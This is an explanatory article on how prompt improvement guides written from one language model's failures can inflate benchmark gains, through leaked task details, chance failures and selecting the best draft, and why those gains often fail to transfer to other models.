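# Prompt guides overfitted to one language model, and tests of whether their gains carry over to other models

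## Improvement guides and the claims made for them

An improvement guide is written advice that evaluators add to a language model's prompt to raise its score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The writer looks at the tasks the model failed, works out what went wrong, and writes instructions meant to prevent the same mistakes. Because this changes only the prompt and not the model, it is inexpensive and works even on models that a company sells access to but does not release.

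Such guides have several names, including playbooks, skill files and, when they sit in a code repository, guidance files. They are common outside benchmarking too. *When Do Prompt-Side Agent Playbooks Transfer?* (Lin, Sun and Zhang, 2026) describes teams that run AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. After enough failures and recoveries, these teams condense what they learned into short instructions on what to check first, which tools to prefer and when to abandon a failing approach.

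A team might report that a model scored 71% on a benchmark with a guide and 52% without one. The claims this 19-point gain can support depend on which tasks and models the team had looked at while writing the guide.

### How evaluators write a guide

In an invented example, a team has a benchmark of 300 spreadsheet tasks. It picks 100 to work on and runs a model, which solves 52. The team then reads the transcripts of the 48 failures and sorts them by type. Each transcript is a full record of what the model wrote, which tools it called and what they returned. The model misread dates in 15 tasks, put the answer on the wrong sheet in 12, and described a plan and then stopped in 9. The other 12 failures have little in common. The team writes a few lines of advice for each common type, adds them to the prompt, and runs the model on the same 100 tasks again. If the model now solves 71, the team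 can stop or repeat the process with the 29 remaining failures.

People can do all of this by hand, but language models now do much of it. Singh, Yadav and Blanco (2026) automate the whole loop in *Error Taxonomy-Guided Prompt Optimization*, using one model to solve the problems and another to sort the failures and write the advice.

Three lines from the spreadsheet guide might look like this:

| Line in the guide | Kind of advice |
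|---|---|
| Dates in these sheets put the day first: 03/04 is 3 April. | A fact about the task |
| Do not stop after describing a plan. Carry it out and save the file. | A correction of one model's habit |
| Recalculate every formula before saving, because the scoring program reads stored values. | Some of each |

The date format is the same whichever model opens the sheet. The second line helps only a model that tends to stop early, and the team wrote it because its model did. The third states a real fact about the scoring program, but the team might not have mentioned it if its model had recalculated without a reminder. Many lines in real guides are probably mixed in this way, so it is hard to tell from reading a guide how much it depends on the model it was developed with.

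Published scores sometimes depend on such advice. When Anthropic announced Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it disclosed a small prompt addition for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software problems. The addition begins with "You should use tools as much as possible, ideally more than 100 times." This is an instruction about how to work, with no facts about any of the problems, and it presumably counters a tendency to stop too soon. For τ2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, Anthropic added text to the airline and telecom instructions to help Claude with its "known failure modes".

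Leiter (2025), in *You should be rewriting your prompts*, gives "Be concise" and "DO NOT BE LAZY" as examples from building software on top of many models. Developers add such instructions to counteract a model's defaults. When the next model has different defaults, the instructions can become useless, and Leiter thinks they may even lower accuracy.

### Terms

The *source model* is the model whose failures the guide came from, or on which the team scored its drafts. A different model can write the guide. Lin and colleagues, for instance, had Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4 write playbooks from the failures of weaker models, which are the source models. A *target model* is any model that the team tests with the finished guide. The source model can also be a target, as in the spreadsheet example.

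A *provider* is the company or laboratory that trains and releases a model. Most providers offer several related models, and a guide based on one of them may suit the others better than it suits another provider's model.

*Development items* are tasks that somebody looked at, or that a program used to score drafts, while the guide was being written. *Test items* are tasks kept unseen until the guide is final. The spreadsheet team has 100 development items and 200 test items, provided it has kept the latter unseen. The *harness* is the software around the model that builds the prompts, runs the tool calls and collects the answers. Changing the harness can change a score even when the guide and the model stay the same, so a fair before-and-after comparison must use the same harness.

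The *gain*, then, is a target model's score with the guide minus its score without it, on the same items and with the same settings. For a model $m$ and a guide $g$,

$$\text{gain}(m, g) = S(m, g) - S(m, \varnothing),$$

where $S$ is the score and $\varnothing$ stands for the prompt with no guide. In *SkillRevise* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 solved 16 of 57 tasks without help and 33 with skill files produced with GPT-5.5, on tasks that GPT-5.5 had already solved. GPT-5.5 is the source, Opus 4.7 the target, and the gain is 17 tasks, or about 30 percentage points. Anthropic's 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified, by contrast, is a score and not a gain, since the announcement gives no figure without the added sentence.

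### Unseen items and unseen models

Overfitting means adjusting something so closely to the cases at hand that it works worse on others. A guide can overfit in two ways, and the standard formula for prompt optimization, the automated search for better prompts, shows where both come in. Ye, Axmed and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Engineering a Prompt Engineer*, write the goal as

$$p^* = \arg\max_{p} \sum_{(x,y) \in D_{dev}} f(M_{task}(x;p),\, y).$$

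Here $x$ is a task and $y$ its correct answer, $M_{task}(x;p)$ is the model's output when the prompt is $p$, and $f$ is the scoring rule. The search keeps the prompt with the highest total score. The development items $D_{dev}$ and the model $M_{task}$ stay fixed throughout, so part of the winning prompt's score can come from peculiarities of those items or of that model. Crossing these two possibilities gives a table of four cells.

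| | Source model (seen) | Models that played no part in the guide (unseen) |
|---|---|---|
| **Development items (seen)** | The score that the writing loop produces. Both kinds of overfitting can raise it. | Whether the advice works for other models, on tasks the writers already knew. |
| **Test items (unseen)** | Whether the advice works on new tasks, for this model only. | Whether the advice works on new tasks for new models. |

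Reading down the table reveals advice that fits only particular tasks. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) gives a clear example from prompts for checking AI-written clinical notes. A search that accepted or rejected prompts by their results on 20 consultations could show an improvement of five to seven points on those consultations, but the improvement disappeared on 47 consultations kept out of the search.

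Hidden test items, however, can't reveal whether advice fits only one model. If the spreadsheet model tends to describe a plan and stop, it will do so on the 200 hidden tasks as well as on the 100 visible ones, and the line against stopping will help on both. The gain on hidden tasks is real, but it doesn't show whether the line would help a model that never had the habit. Finding out requires a test on another model, which is a move to the right in the table. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that system prompts optimized for one model changed accuracy by −1.4% on average when applied to other models on 400 language-inference questions.

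Testing a guide on new models also doesn't replace testing it on new items. Suppose someone on the spreadsheet team reads task 14 too closely and adds to the guide the line "totals exclude refunds", which is true of that task and few others. Every model will do better on task 14. A test on ten unseen models would not reveal the problem if it reused the development items.

A study can easily end up in the top-right cell by accident. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) optimized prompts on one set of 559 chess puzzles and kept another 559 for testing. For their transfer experiment, they picked each source model's prompt by its best single run on the test puzzles, then tried it on other models with the same puzzles. They deliberately kept the puzzles fixed to isolate the effect of changing the model,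 and the design does that. But because the test puzzles had helped to choose the prompts, they were no longer strictly unseen in the transfer experiment.

### Three claims that a higher score may support

The most modest claim is that the guide helps this model. Supporting it requires the bottom-left cell, with a gain measured on test items. This is enough for a company that runs one model and wants better spreadsheets from it, and a line that corrects that model's habits is not a defect. Once the provider replaces the model, though, Leiter's warning about changed defaults applies and someone has to measure the gain again.

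The broader claim that the guide helps models in general needs results in the bottom-right cell from more than one model, because the same text can help different models by very different amounts. *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption* (2026) tests a single skill file, drawn from GPT-5.4's runs on spreadsheet tasks, on six target models. The file added 1.8 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.5 for Qwen3.5-35B, so testing only one of those two would have given quite a wrong idea of its effect on models in general. A second file, drawn from the runs of the much weaker Qwen3.5-9B, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.0 points.

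The claim that model A beats model B when both have the guide can be misleading, even though both get identical text. If the team wrote the guide from A's failures, A's score belongs in the left column of the table and B's in the right, and the difference between them reflects both A's ability and the guide's better fit to A. A comparison of the models themselves needs both scores to come from the bottom-right cell, which means that neither model was used to write the guide.

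Published comparisons often don't give both models the same text. In the Claude Sonnet 4.5 announcement, Anthropic took its rivals' scores from OpenAI's and Google's publications and from public leaderboards, while some of Claude's scores came from runs with the added advice. Anthropic disclosed all of this, so readers can allow for the difference, but they don't know how many points to adjust by.

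Leiter argues for the opposite rule, that developers should rewrite the prompt for each model before judging it, because carrying an old prompt over to a new model makes the comparison unfair. Such a comparison puts both models in the left column, each with its own guide. It measures how well each model does after tailoring, so the result depends partly on whether both got the same amount of effort. This can be the right measure for someone choosing a product, but it supports a different claim from the one about a shared guide, and a report should state which claim it is making.

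### Early tests

Evaluators took precautions against overfitting prompts to test questions before they paid much attention to overfitting them to one model. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) developed Medprompt, a way of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4 to answer medical exam questions. Medprompt picks worked examples similar to each question, has GPT-4 write the reasoning for those examples, and takes a majority vote over several runs with the answer options shuffled. Although it is a procedure rather than a list of advice, it carries the same risk of overfitting, because its designers tried many variants and kept what scored well. They therefore set aside a random 20% of each dataset as an "eyes-off" split, which they didn't examine or optimize against before the final test. They had seen no similar precaution in earlier studies.

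Medprompt averaged 90.6% on the questions its designers had worked with and 91.3% on the eyes-off questions, and it scored higher on the eyes-off questions in six of nine datasets. This is good evidence against overfitting to the questions. Nori and colleagues also tried the method on exams in other fields, such as law and accounting, where it improved on a plain prompt by about as much as it had in medicine. But every Medprompt score in the paper is a GPT-4 score, so the right-hand column of the table is empty and the paper doesn't show whether the gains carry over to other models.

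In a side experiment, Nori and colleagues gave GPT-4 five fixed examples with each question from one medical dataset. It answered 86.9% of the questions correctly when the examples contained reasoning it had written itself, and 83.8% when they contained reasoning that clinical experts had written for a different model. One explanation they offer is that the self-written reasoning suited GPT-4's own strengths and limitations. Another is that it was more neutral. A trial on other models might have shown which explanation was right, but testing GPT-4 on more hidden questions could not have.

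In 2023, Ye and colleagues introduced PE2, a method in which GPT-4 inspects another model's errors and rewrites its prompt. In a 2024 revision of their paper, they tested whether optimized prompts also work on other models. They tried five prompts for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, on four new models. One prompt was the well-known all-purpose line "Let's think step by step." The other four had been optimized, two for OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and two for Google's PaLM 2-L. The optimized prompts generally beat the all-purpose line on Mistral 7B and Yi 6B, but the all-purpose line beat all four of them on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Ye and colleagues suspected that the phrase was in this model's training data, but could not check because OpenAI had not disclosed that data.

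The researchers concluded that optimization tends to find prompts that suit one model and do not reliably generalize to others. The evidence is thin, since they tested only a handful of prompts on one dataset. They also point out that PromptAgent, another optimization method, had given the opposite result, perhaps because the researchers capped their own prompts at 50 or 200 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Most improvement guides are far longer.

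Later experiments have examined the question with many more models and longer texts. Lin and colleagues tested 135 combinations of playbook, target model and type of customer service. Lesort and colleagues moved chess prompts between models in 49 pairings. The average score rose in 31 pairings, fell in 16 and stayed the same in two.

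## How the source model's score becomes inflated

A team that has just finished a guide usually has one result, the source model's score on the development items. That score can overstate how much the guide helps language models in general, for four reasons. The guide may contain details of particular tasks. Some of the original failures may have been bad luck that would not have recurred even without the guide. The team may have tried many drafts and kept one that scored best by chance. The guide may also correct mistakes that this model makes often but other models rarely make. Several of these problems can occur at once, and a test that detects one can miss another.

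### Answers and hints from particular tasks

The writer of a guide reads failed tasks alongside their correct answers, so they can easily include details specific to one task, like the line about refunds from task 14. Five such lines in the spreadsheet guide could raise the score by five points on the 100 development tasks and by little or nothing on the 200 test tasks. Testing other models on the development tasks would not reveal this inflation, because they can use the same hints. Only unseen tasks can reveal it.

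Singh and colleagues print a sample guide for AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, that shows how the source model's score can become inflated. The guide illustrates calculation errors with a problem about an equilateral triangle inscribed in a circle, and gives both the wrong answer, 16, and the correct one, 378. The example looks like it came from one of the 90 problems that their method learned from. This overlap can't explain their main results, because they scored the finished guides on 30 problems from a later year's exam.

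Some of Singh and colleagues' side experiments are more prone to inflated scores because they were scored on the development problems. One compared full guides with short ones that had only a sentence or two on each type of error. The full guides scored about 2.2 points higher on average across two datasets. Singh and colleagues conclude that detailed advice is better, and it may well be. But if the full guides' worked examples come from the problems used for scoring, leaked details could account for part of the difference.

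*Regimes* (Nakajima, 2026) compared gains on development questions with gains on held-out ones. Regimes is an automated loop that sorts a model's failures by cause, has a model write a repair, and keeps the repair if it passes tests on both development and held-out questions. The questions came from LongMemEval-S, a benchmark of 500 questions about long chat histories. Each main run used 50 for development and held out another 100. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions and wrote the repairs.

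In an early run, the added instructions raised the development score by 18 points, from 70% to 88%, but raised the score on held-out questions by only 4 points. The instructions included an example about "how many weddings" and another about distinguishing a sale price from an original price. Nakajima identifies clauses like these as the ones that failed to generalize. The other instructions were broader, such as counting across all the chat sessions and answering directly when the evidence is there. Similar advice reappeared in later runs.

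The evidence against those two clauses is indirect. The run saved only its overall held-out score, so nobody can trace the missing points to particular lines. The 18 missing points also amount to only nine of the 50 questions, and luck probably contributed to some of them.

A later run recorded the result for every question. Its instructions raised Sonnet 4.6's held-out score from 74% to 82%, fixing ten answers and breaking two that had been correct without the guide. One of the two questions asked how many times the user had worn a new pair of shoes. Answering it required adding up six occasions, but a clause in the guide told the model always to use the most recent value when a fact had changed. The other question asked which bike the user had serviced the previous weekend. There, a clause about finding a person's age by subtracting the birth year from the year of an event pushed the model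 towards arithmetic.

These clauses are rules that the writing model drew from a few questions and stated too broadly, and they contain no answers. Held-out questions revealed the problem, but when they come from the same benchmark, they are worse at catching advice that fits the whole benchmark. The clause about recent values, for instance, applied to questions that LongMemEval labels "knowledge-update". A hint about how a benchmark labels, words or scores its questions helps as much on the hidden questions as on the visible ones, but it may be useless elsewhere. A team needs tasks from another source to test whether the hint still helps.

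### Failures that were partly chance

A language model may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, even at temperature zero, the setting at which the model always picks its most likely next token. Nakajima attributes the remaining variation to the way providers batch requests, to differences in hardware and to unannounced updates. The variation can be large. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested whether prompts for checking clinical notes produced a lower score for a note with a missing fact than for the complete version. In three runs on identical notes, the share of pairs that one prompt ordered correctly ranged from 53.1% to 64.9%.

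A list of failures therefore includes some items that the model failed by chance. Suppose a model always fails 40 of 100 items, always solves another 40, and has an even chance of solving each of the remaining 20. The table shows the average results when a team runs the model twice and changes nothing in between.

| Items | Solved in the first run | Solved in a second run of all 100 | Newly solved when the team reruns only the failures |
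|---|---|---|---|
| 40 that always fail | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 that always succeed | 40 | 40 | (not rerun) |
| 20 coin flips | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| **Total** | **50** | **50** | **5** |

The first run leaves 50 failures, 10 of them on tasks that the model passes about half the time. When the team reruns the 50 failed tasks, about five of those 10 now succeed by chance. If the team added a guide between the runs, the guide seems to have fixed five tasks and raised the score to 55. But the team never reran the tasks that passed the first time, and about five of those would now have failed by chance.

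The same reasoning works for any mixture of items. If the model solves item $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected number of false repairs is

$$\sum_i (1-p_i)\,p_i,$$

because the item has to fail once and then succeed. The expected number of items that go from success to failure is the same sum, which is why the full score stays level on average. In the example it is 20 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 5.

In effect, the team has given the model a second attempt at every task it failed and credited the guide with the result. A second round on the 45 remaining failures appears to repair another two or three, and after several rounds the score approaches 60 even though the guide is empty.

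In one of the weaker runs in Regimes, the final instructions raised the held-out score from 78% to 79%. This net gain came from seven answers that changed from wrong to right and six that changed from right to wrong. If Nakajima had rerun only the 22 original failures, the results would have shown seven repairs and no losses.

The easiest way to expose false repairs is to rerun all the development items both with and without the guide. It's better to average several of these comparisons, because a single one can mislead. In the 20-coin example, two full runs typically differ by about three points in either direction. Testing on unseen items or unseen models also exposes false repairs, as long as the team runs every item with and without the guide, because nobody chose the items on the basis that the model being tested had just failed them.

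Chance failures also affect what goes into a guide. Someone who reads the transcript of a chance failure will usually find a mistake and can write advice against it, even if the model would have avoided it on the next try. Such advice makes the guide longer and fixes little. Singh and colleagues run the model five times on each development problem before they sort the failures. They do this to collect a wider variety of errors, but the repeats also help with chance failures, since an error that recurs counts for more than one that appeared once.

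### Keeping the best of many drafts

Most methods for writing guides produce several drafts, score them all on the development items and keep the winner. Suppose that a team writes 20 drafts that are all equally good, and that the model's true success rate with each of them is 50%. With 100 items, each measured score has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 100} = 0.05,$$

or 5 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors above the truth. The winning draft therefore seems to score about 59%, which is 9 points too high.

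Statisticians call this the winner's curse. It appears whenever researchers compare several alternatives on one labelled dataset and then report the winner's score on that dataset. As *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out, the effect doesn't depend on training. It occurs even when every draft is measured correctly.

The bias is smaller when all the drafts are tested on the same items, as they normally are. If the 100 items happen to be easy, every draft scores higher. Only the part of the error that differs between drafts affects which one wins. If the drafts' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bias in the example falls from 9.3 points to 6.6, and at a correlation of 0.75 it falls to 4.7. Easy items still raise the winner's score, but this mostly cancels out of the gain, because the run without a guide used the same items.

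Real drafts also differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is deserved. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive a formula for this case. For a single round of selection on fresh items, and with the notation simplified, the winner's expected overstatement is

$$\kappa_K \, \frac{e^2}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}.$$

Here $e$ is the standard error of the part of the measurement that the drafts do not share, and $s$ is the standard deviation of their true quality. The factor $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ independent draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.03 for 4 drafts, 1.77 for 16 and 1.87 for 20. When the drafts are equally good, $s$ is zero and the formula gives the 9 points above. If $s$ and $e$ are both 5 points, the winner of 20 drafts appears to beat the average draft by 13.2 points, and half of that lead is real. Choosing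 the best-scoring draft is therefore still sensible, but it is a mistake to report the score it won with.

A loop that tests one draft at a time and keeps it if it scores higher has the same problem. If a draft lowers the true score by 5 points and the measured change has a standard error of 5 points, the draft will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measured change is an average gain of 2.6 points, which is 7.6 points too high.

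Many prompt rewrites seem to bring no real improvement. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and mathematics tasks. In each round, the model wrote four new versions after seeing some of its failures, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites, depending on the setting, were real improvements on a separate set of 600 items.

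In a preregistered study, Hu and Tang compared the final instruction's score on the items used to select it with its accuracy on 600 unseen items. The selection score was 13 to 20 points higher when the loop had 16 selection items, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256. They also found inflated validation scores in two established prompt optimizers, GEPA and MIPROv2. With 16 validation items, the inflation reached 26 points for GEPA and 7 for MIPROv2.

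None of the stricter rules tested for accepting a rewrite, including statistical tests, beat keeping whichever version scored higher over whole runs. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 items not used in the selection did remove the average bias from the reported gain. A single such estimate was still off by about 6 points, so detecting a gain of 3 or 4 points requires many more than 64 test items.

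In the clinical-notes study, gains on 20 consultations disappeared on 47 held-out ones. The researchers used GEPA to improve two AI checkers. For one of them, the winning prompt gained 5.2 points on the first set but scored 2.3 points lower than the original prompt on the second. The 95% interval for that second figure, −7.4 to +2.7, is compatible with a small improvement but not with one of 5 points.

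The first result was weak evidence for the new prompt even before the held-out consultations failed to confirm it. On the 20 consultations used to choose the prompt, the new prompt did better in eight comparisons and worse in three. Tossing a fair coin 11 times gives a split at least that uneven 23% of the time (p = 0.23). For the other checker, the winning prompt gained 0.4 points on the held-out consultations, well within the noise of about 6 points in a single run of the original prompt.

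An earlier search in the same project checked one requirement on only 22 faultless notes. The winner among its 21 candidate prompts wrongly flagged 2 of the notes, or 9.1%, which met the researchers' limit of 10%. On new data it wrongly flagged 49 of 224, or 21.9%. With 22 notes, each flag moves the rate by 4.5 points, so a prompt could easily get under the limit by luck.

A prompt may still be useful even if its gain doesn't reappear. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* reports that the winning prompt from that earlier search told the checker to list every fact in the consultation and then look for each one in the note. The search had run its prompts without extended reasoning. When the researchers later allowed the checker to use it, the share of pairs it ordered correctly rose from 54.6% to 66.9% with the same prompt.

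The right way to check whether a draft won by luck is to test it on unseen items, because trying a new model on the same 100 development items may remove only part of the inflation. The new model's runs do not repeat the random luck of the first model's runs. But the draft may also have won because its wording happens to suit those items, and it may suit them for the new model too.

Held-out questions stop serving this purpose once a team uses them to choose between versions of a prompt. In the Regimes run that ended one point up, the loop used the same 100 held-out questions to decide whether to accept each revision of the instructions. It accepted five successive revisions, and one of the gains measured along the way was 9 points. Nakajima reports the final gain of 1 point, reasoning that picking the largest would be selection on the outcome. Nakajima also proposes that a clean test would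 use a third set of questions, used neither to write nor to accept the instructions.

### Comparing gains instead of scores

A score may drop on unseen items because those items are harder, and not only because of overfitting. In one Regimes run, Sonnet 4.6 scored 58% on the development questions and 78% on the held-out ones before the loop had added any instructions. A 20-point difference between two small samples from the same benchmark would hide the effect of most guides.

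Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026) also warn in *OWE-Bench* that a raw gap between scores on provided and hidden cases is not evidence of overfitting, since the hidden cases can be harder or can differ from the provided ones by design. Their benchmark has 26 long engineering tasks, in which AI agents build or improve something over many hours. On the tasks where they could make the comparison, the agents' finished work scored 18 points higher on the cases provided during development than on hidden ones. Some of this gap was due to overfitting. For example, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a program that reproduced two example machine parts perfectly from drawings, but scored only 0.14 and 0.00 out of 1 on two hidden parts of the same kinds.

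For one task, the design of concrete buildings, the best-known designs served as a reference. The agents' gap was about 0.11 larger than the gap for those designs on the task's scoring scale. Around half of this excess was associated with the size of the buildings, which counted for more in the hidden set.

Teams that test guides have an easier solution. They can measure how much the guide improves on the same prompt without it, then compare that gain on development items with the gain on test items. Harder items lower the scores both with and without the guide, so much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. Some of it remains because a guide can add little on a set where the model already has few failures to fix.

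### Failures that are common in one model

Suppose that nothing has leaked, the spreadsheet team has averaged over many runs, and it wrote only one draft, so the guide really raises the source model's score from 52% to 71%. Another model can still gain much less, because its gain depends on how often it makes the mistakes that the guide addresses.

The table continues the invented example under two assumptions. The first is that the advice fixes the same share of each type of error for both models: two thirds of the date errors, half of the wrong-sheet errors and a third of the early stops. The second is that the guide never makes a model fail a task it already solved, which is often untrue.

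| Type of failure | Source model: failures in 100 tasks | Source model: repaired | Second model: failures in 100 tasks | Second model: repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreads dates | 15 | 10 | 12 | 8 |
| Puts the answer on the wrong sheet | 12 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Stops after describing a plan | 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| **Gain** | | **19** | | **10** |

Both gains are real, but the second model gains about half as much from the guide because it had fewer of these failures to begin with. The source model would also gain about 19 points on hidden tasks, so only a test on other models can reveal the difference.

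Methods that sort errors into a taxonomy, a list of error types with counts, do not avoid this. They are designed to prevent a different problem, patching the prompt one example at a time. Singh and colleagues argue that a method that edits the prompt after every small batch of errors can easily fit the prompt to those errors. Their method collects all the failures first. The model that writes the guide then looks for the earliest mistake in each transcript and assigns it to an error type, reusing an existing type where it can. The method discards any type that occurred in only one problem, keeps the ten with the most failed attempts, and writes advice for those.

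There is some evidence that the sorting helps. When Singh and colleagues skipped it and wrote the advice directly from ten raw failures, the score fell by 2.4 points on FOLIO, a set of logic problems, and by 0.3 on AIME. The AIME difference is well within the noise, and both figures come from development problems. On separate test problems across six datasets, the guides raised GPT-4.1-mini's average score from 66.1% to 69.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1's from 74.2% to 77.5%.

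All the failures in a taxonomy come from one model. In these experiments, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1 each received guides based on their own failures. The rule against error types found in only one problem removes quirks of individual tasks, but not quirks of the model, which turn up in many problems. Ranking the types by frequency then puts the model's most frequent errors at the top of the guide. This order is right for someone who only wants to improve that model, but a general guide would be better ordered by how common each error is across many models, which can't be determined from one model's failures.

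For each task in OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues publish an analysis of all eight attempts by one model, dividing the lost points among types of failure. They note that because each analysis covers only one model, it shows how those attempts failed, not how common each failure is across models.

In their data, Claude Opus 5.5 lost points on a task that involved compressing a stream of database changes because it predicted little further gain and stopped about an hour early. Someone who had read only that analysis might put "use all the available time" near the top of a guide. Opus 5.5 used 75% of its time on average over the whole benchmark, so the advice would address its tendency to stop early. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol already used 95%, so the advice could change very little for them. Nobody has tested this advice, but the figures suggest that any benefit would differ between models.

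Other failures in these analyses look more general. Cole and colleagues examined the seven tasks on which development scores predicted hidden scores least well. In five of them, the agent's main failure was not testing its work on cases like the hidden ones. The analyses cover three models, so many models might share this weakness. It might also be specific to those seven tasks, and because only one model was analysed per task, these explanations can't be separated.

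An instruction aimed at a common failure is worth including in a guide only if it fixes that failure. In a follow-up experiment on two of the benchmark's tasks, Cole and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol one more hour to improve their finished work. In half of the runs, an added instruction told the agents to check every change on the provided cases and to resubmit the original if nothing did better. The instruction clearly affected their behavior, with agents resubmitting their original work in 18% of runs instead of 3%, but it changed their scores by only −0.1 points (95% interval −1.8 to 1.7).

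Using a different model to write the guide doesn't remove the source model's influence either. Nakajima repeated the five main Regimes runs with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the repairs, while Sonnet 4.6 still answered the questions. In three runs, the held-out gains were 11, 9 and 6 points, each within about a point of the original. In the other two, the loop accepted nothing that Haiku 4.5 wrote. The three successful runs are evidence that the gains did not depend on Sonnet 4.6 having special insight into its own mistakes. But Haiku 4.5 wrote every repair in response to a failure by Sonnet 4.6, and the loop still used Sonnet 4.6's scores to decide which repairs to keep. Nakajima therefore does not claim that the instructions would help another model.

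### False gains and true gains that do not generalize

Leaked details, chance failures and lucky drafts all produce a false gain that disappears on new tasks, even with the source model. A company that uses only that model therefore pays for a longer prompt and gets less than the reported improvement. Evaluators can prevent this by rerunning every item with and without the guide, and by taking the final measurement on items that weren't used to write or choose the guide.

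Advice that fits one model's habits produces a real gain on that model, and the company keeps it. The gain is misleading only when someone presents it as the guide's effect on models in general or uses it to rank the source model above a rival. In those cases the measurement is correct but the claim is too broad, which can be fixed by narrowing the claim or testing other models.

The same guide can have both faults. If the spreadsheet guide had added 19 points on the development tasks and 12 on the 200 hidden ones, about 7 points of the development gain would have been inflation, allowing for noise in both figures. The other 12 would be real for the source model, but another model might gain 12 points from the guide, or 3, or none. Testing the source model on more hidden tasks would give a more precise estimate of its own gain, but would not show how much another model would gain.

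## Why a guide that helps one model can fail on another

In the spreadsheet example, a guide raised the source model's score by 19 points and a second model's by 10, because the second model made fewer of the mistakes that the guide corrects. The calculation assumed that advice doesn't harm a model that doesn't need it. But in practice, a guide can raise one model's score and lower another's, even if everything in it is true, because models respond differently to the same instruction.

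### Advice that the target does not need

Some advice doesn't apply to the target model. In the chess experiments by Lesort and colleagues, Jev 1.13 picks its answer from the list of legal moves, so advice on how to write down a move could not help it.

If a model already has the habit that a guide recommends, the guide can make the model overdo it. This happened to Cursor, the maker of an AI code editor, while it was tuning its prompts for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* draws on that work. According to PromptHub's *how to get better outputs from gpt 5*, a passage in one of Cursor's main prompts urged the model to gather information thoroughly. The passage worked well with older models but led GPT-5 to run repetitive searches, and Cursor fixed the problem by softening the wording. OpenAI's *gpt 5 for coding cheatsheet* describes GPT-5 as thorough by default, so it hadn't needed the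 encouragement. These accounts give no scores, so the size of the effect is unknown.

A guide written for one model can also fail on a later model from the same provider. *Official Claude Prompting*, by prosperinai, quotes Anthropic's warning that prompts written to make earlier models use their tools more often may make Claude Opus 4.5 use them too much. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* now links to separate pages for different models, and the page for Claude Fable 5.2 covers prompts and harnesses designed for earlier models.

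A guide can also replace a good approach with a worse one. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared runs with and without skill files on tasks where the files had lowered the score. It concluded that on an exam-scheduling task, where the score fell by 7.4 points, a generic recipe had displaced a stronger strategy that the agent used on its own. On two control-engineering tasks, where scores fell by 5.6 points each, the file had steered agents towards a heavy optimization method when a simpler one would have worked. These explanations come from reading transcripts, so they are plausible but untested.

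### Instructions that the target follows badly

Some guides require more than the target model can do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving to Match Capabilities*, ran seven models on 607 tasks with and without human-written skill files. They then selected 103 tasks on which the files helped stronger models clearly more than weak ones. On these tasks, the files raised GPT-5.6-luna's score by 31.1 points and lowered the score of Gemma-4-E4B, a small Google model, by 8.8. Much of this gap comes from how the tasks were selected. Across all 607 tasks, every model gained a little, and the gains showed no clear relation to model strength.

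The transcripts show that in 86% of the weak models' failed runs on the selected tasks, the model broke a requirement already in the skill file. Some runs stopped after one or two tool calls. In others, the model treated a file format such as xlsx as a tool it could call, or mistook an example in the skill file for the task. When a much stronger model, Kimi-K3, rewrote the files for weak models, the three weak models' average score rose from 0.29 to 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1. This suggests that wording was part of the problem, although Kimi-K3 also saw each task and may have added useful content.

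A wrong line in a guide may do more harm to a capable model that follows it faithfully than to a weaker model that can't carry it out. In *MetaKernelBench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), six models wrote notes while programming a graphics chip in one language, then used those notes to solve the same problem in another language. When the notes did harm, the larger models had mostly followed misleading advice, while the two models with the lowest pass rates had mostly made execution errors of their own. This is only indirect evidence, because each model used its own notes and the study did not test transfer between models.

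Models also differ in how literally they follow instructions. In *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents*, Shepard and Albrecht (2026) gave two models the same general advice on fixing bugs. It raised the score of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B-A3B by 2.8 points and lowered that of NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B by 3.8. One instruction was to keep the first patch (a set of code edits) minimal. On one task, Nemotron's patch imported a function but never used it. Shepard and Albrecht attribute about half of Nemotron's loss to poorer patches like this one and the rest to tasks on which it produced no usable patch, often because it stopped issuing commands and wrote about what it might do instead. The loss was 19 tasks out of 500 in a single run, so some of it may be due to chance.

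In an experiment by Gloaguen and colleagues, agents used one tool 160 times as often when a guidance file mentioned it. Whether that helps depends on the tool and the task. Skills can also fail when agents follow them too rigidly or use them in the wrong context, according to *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026).

### Assumptions about the working conditions

A guide may depend on details of its original setting, such as where to save the answer, which software is available or how many steps the agent can take. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) collects 125 cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 failed a task with one skill file but solved it with another file or with none. In 24 of them the model put its work in the wrong place, and in 13 the file didn't suit the software environment. In most of the others, the model got a required part of the task wrong or left it out.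 Each case compares only two runs, so a few may be chance failures.

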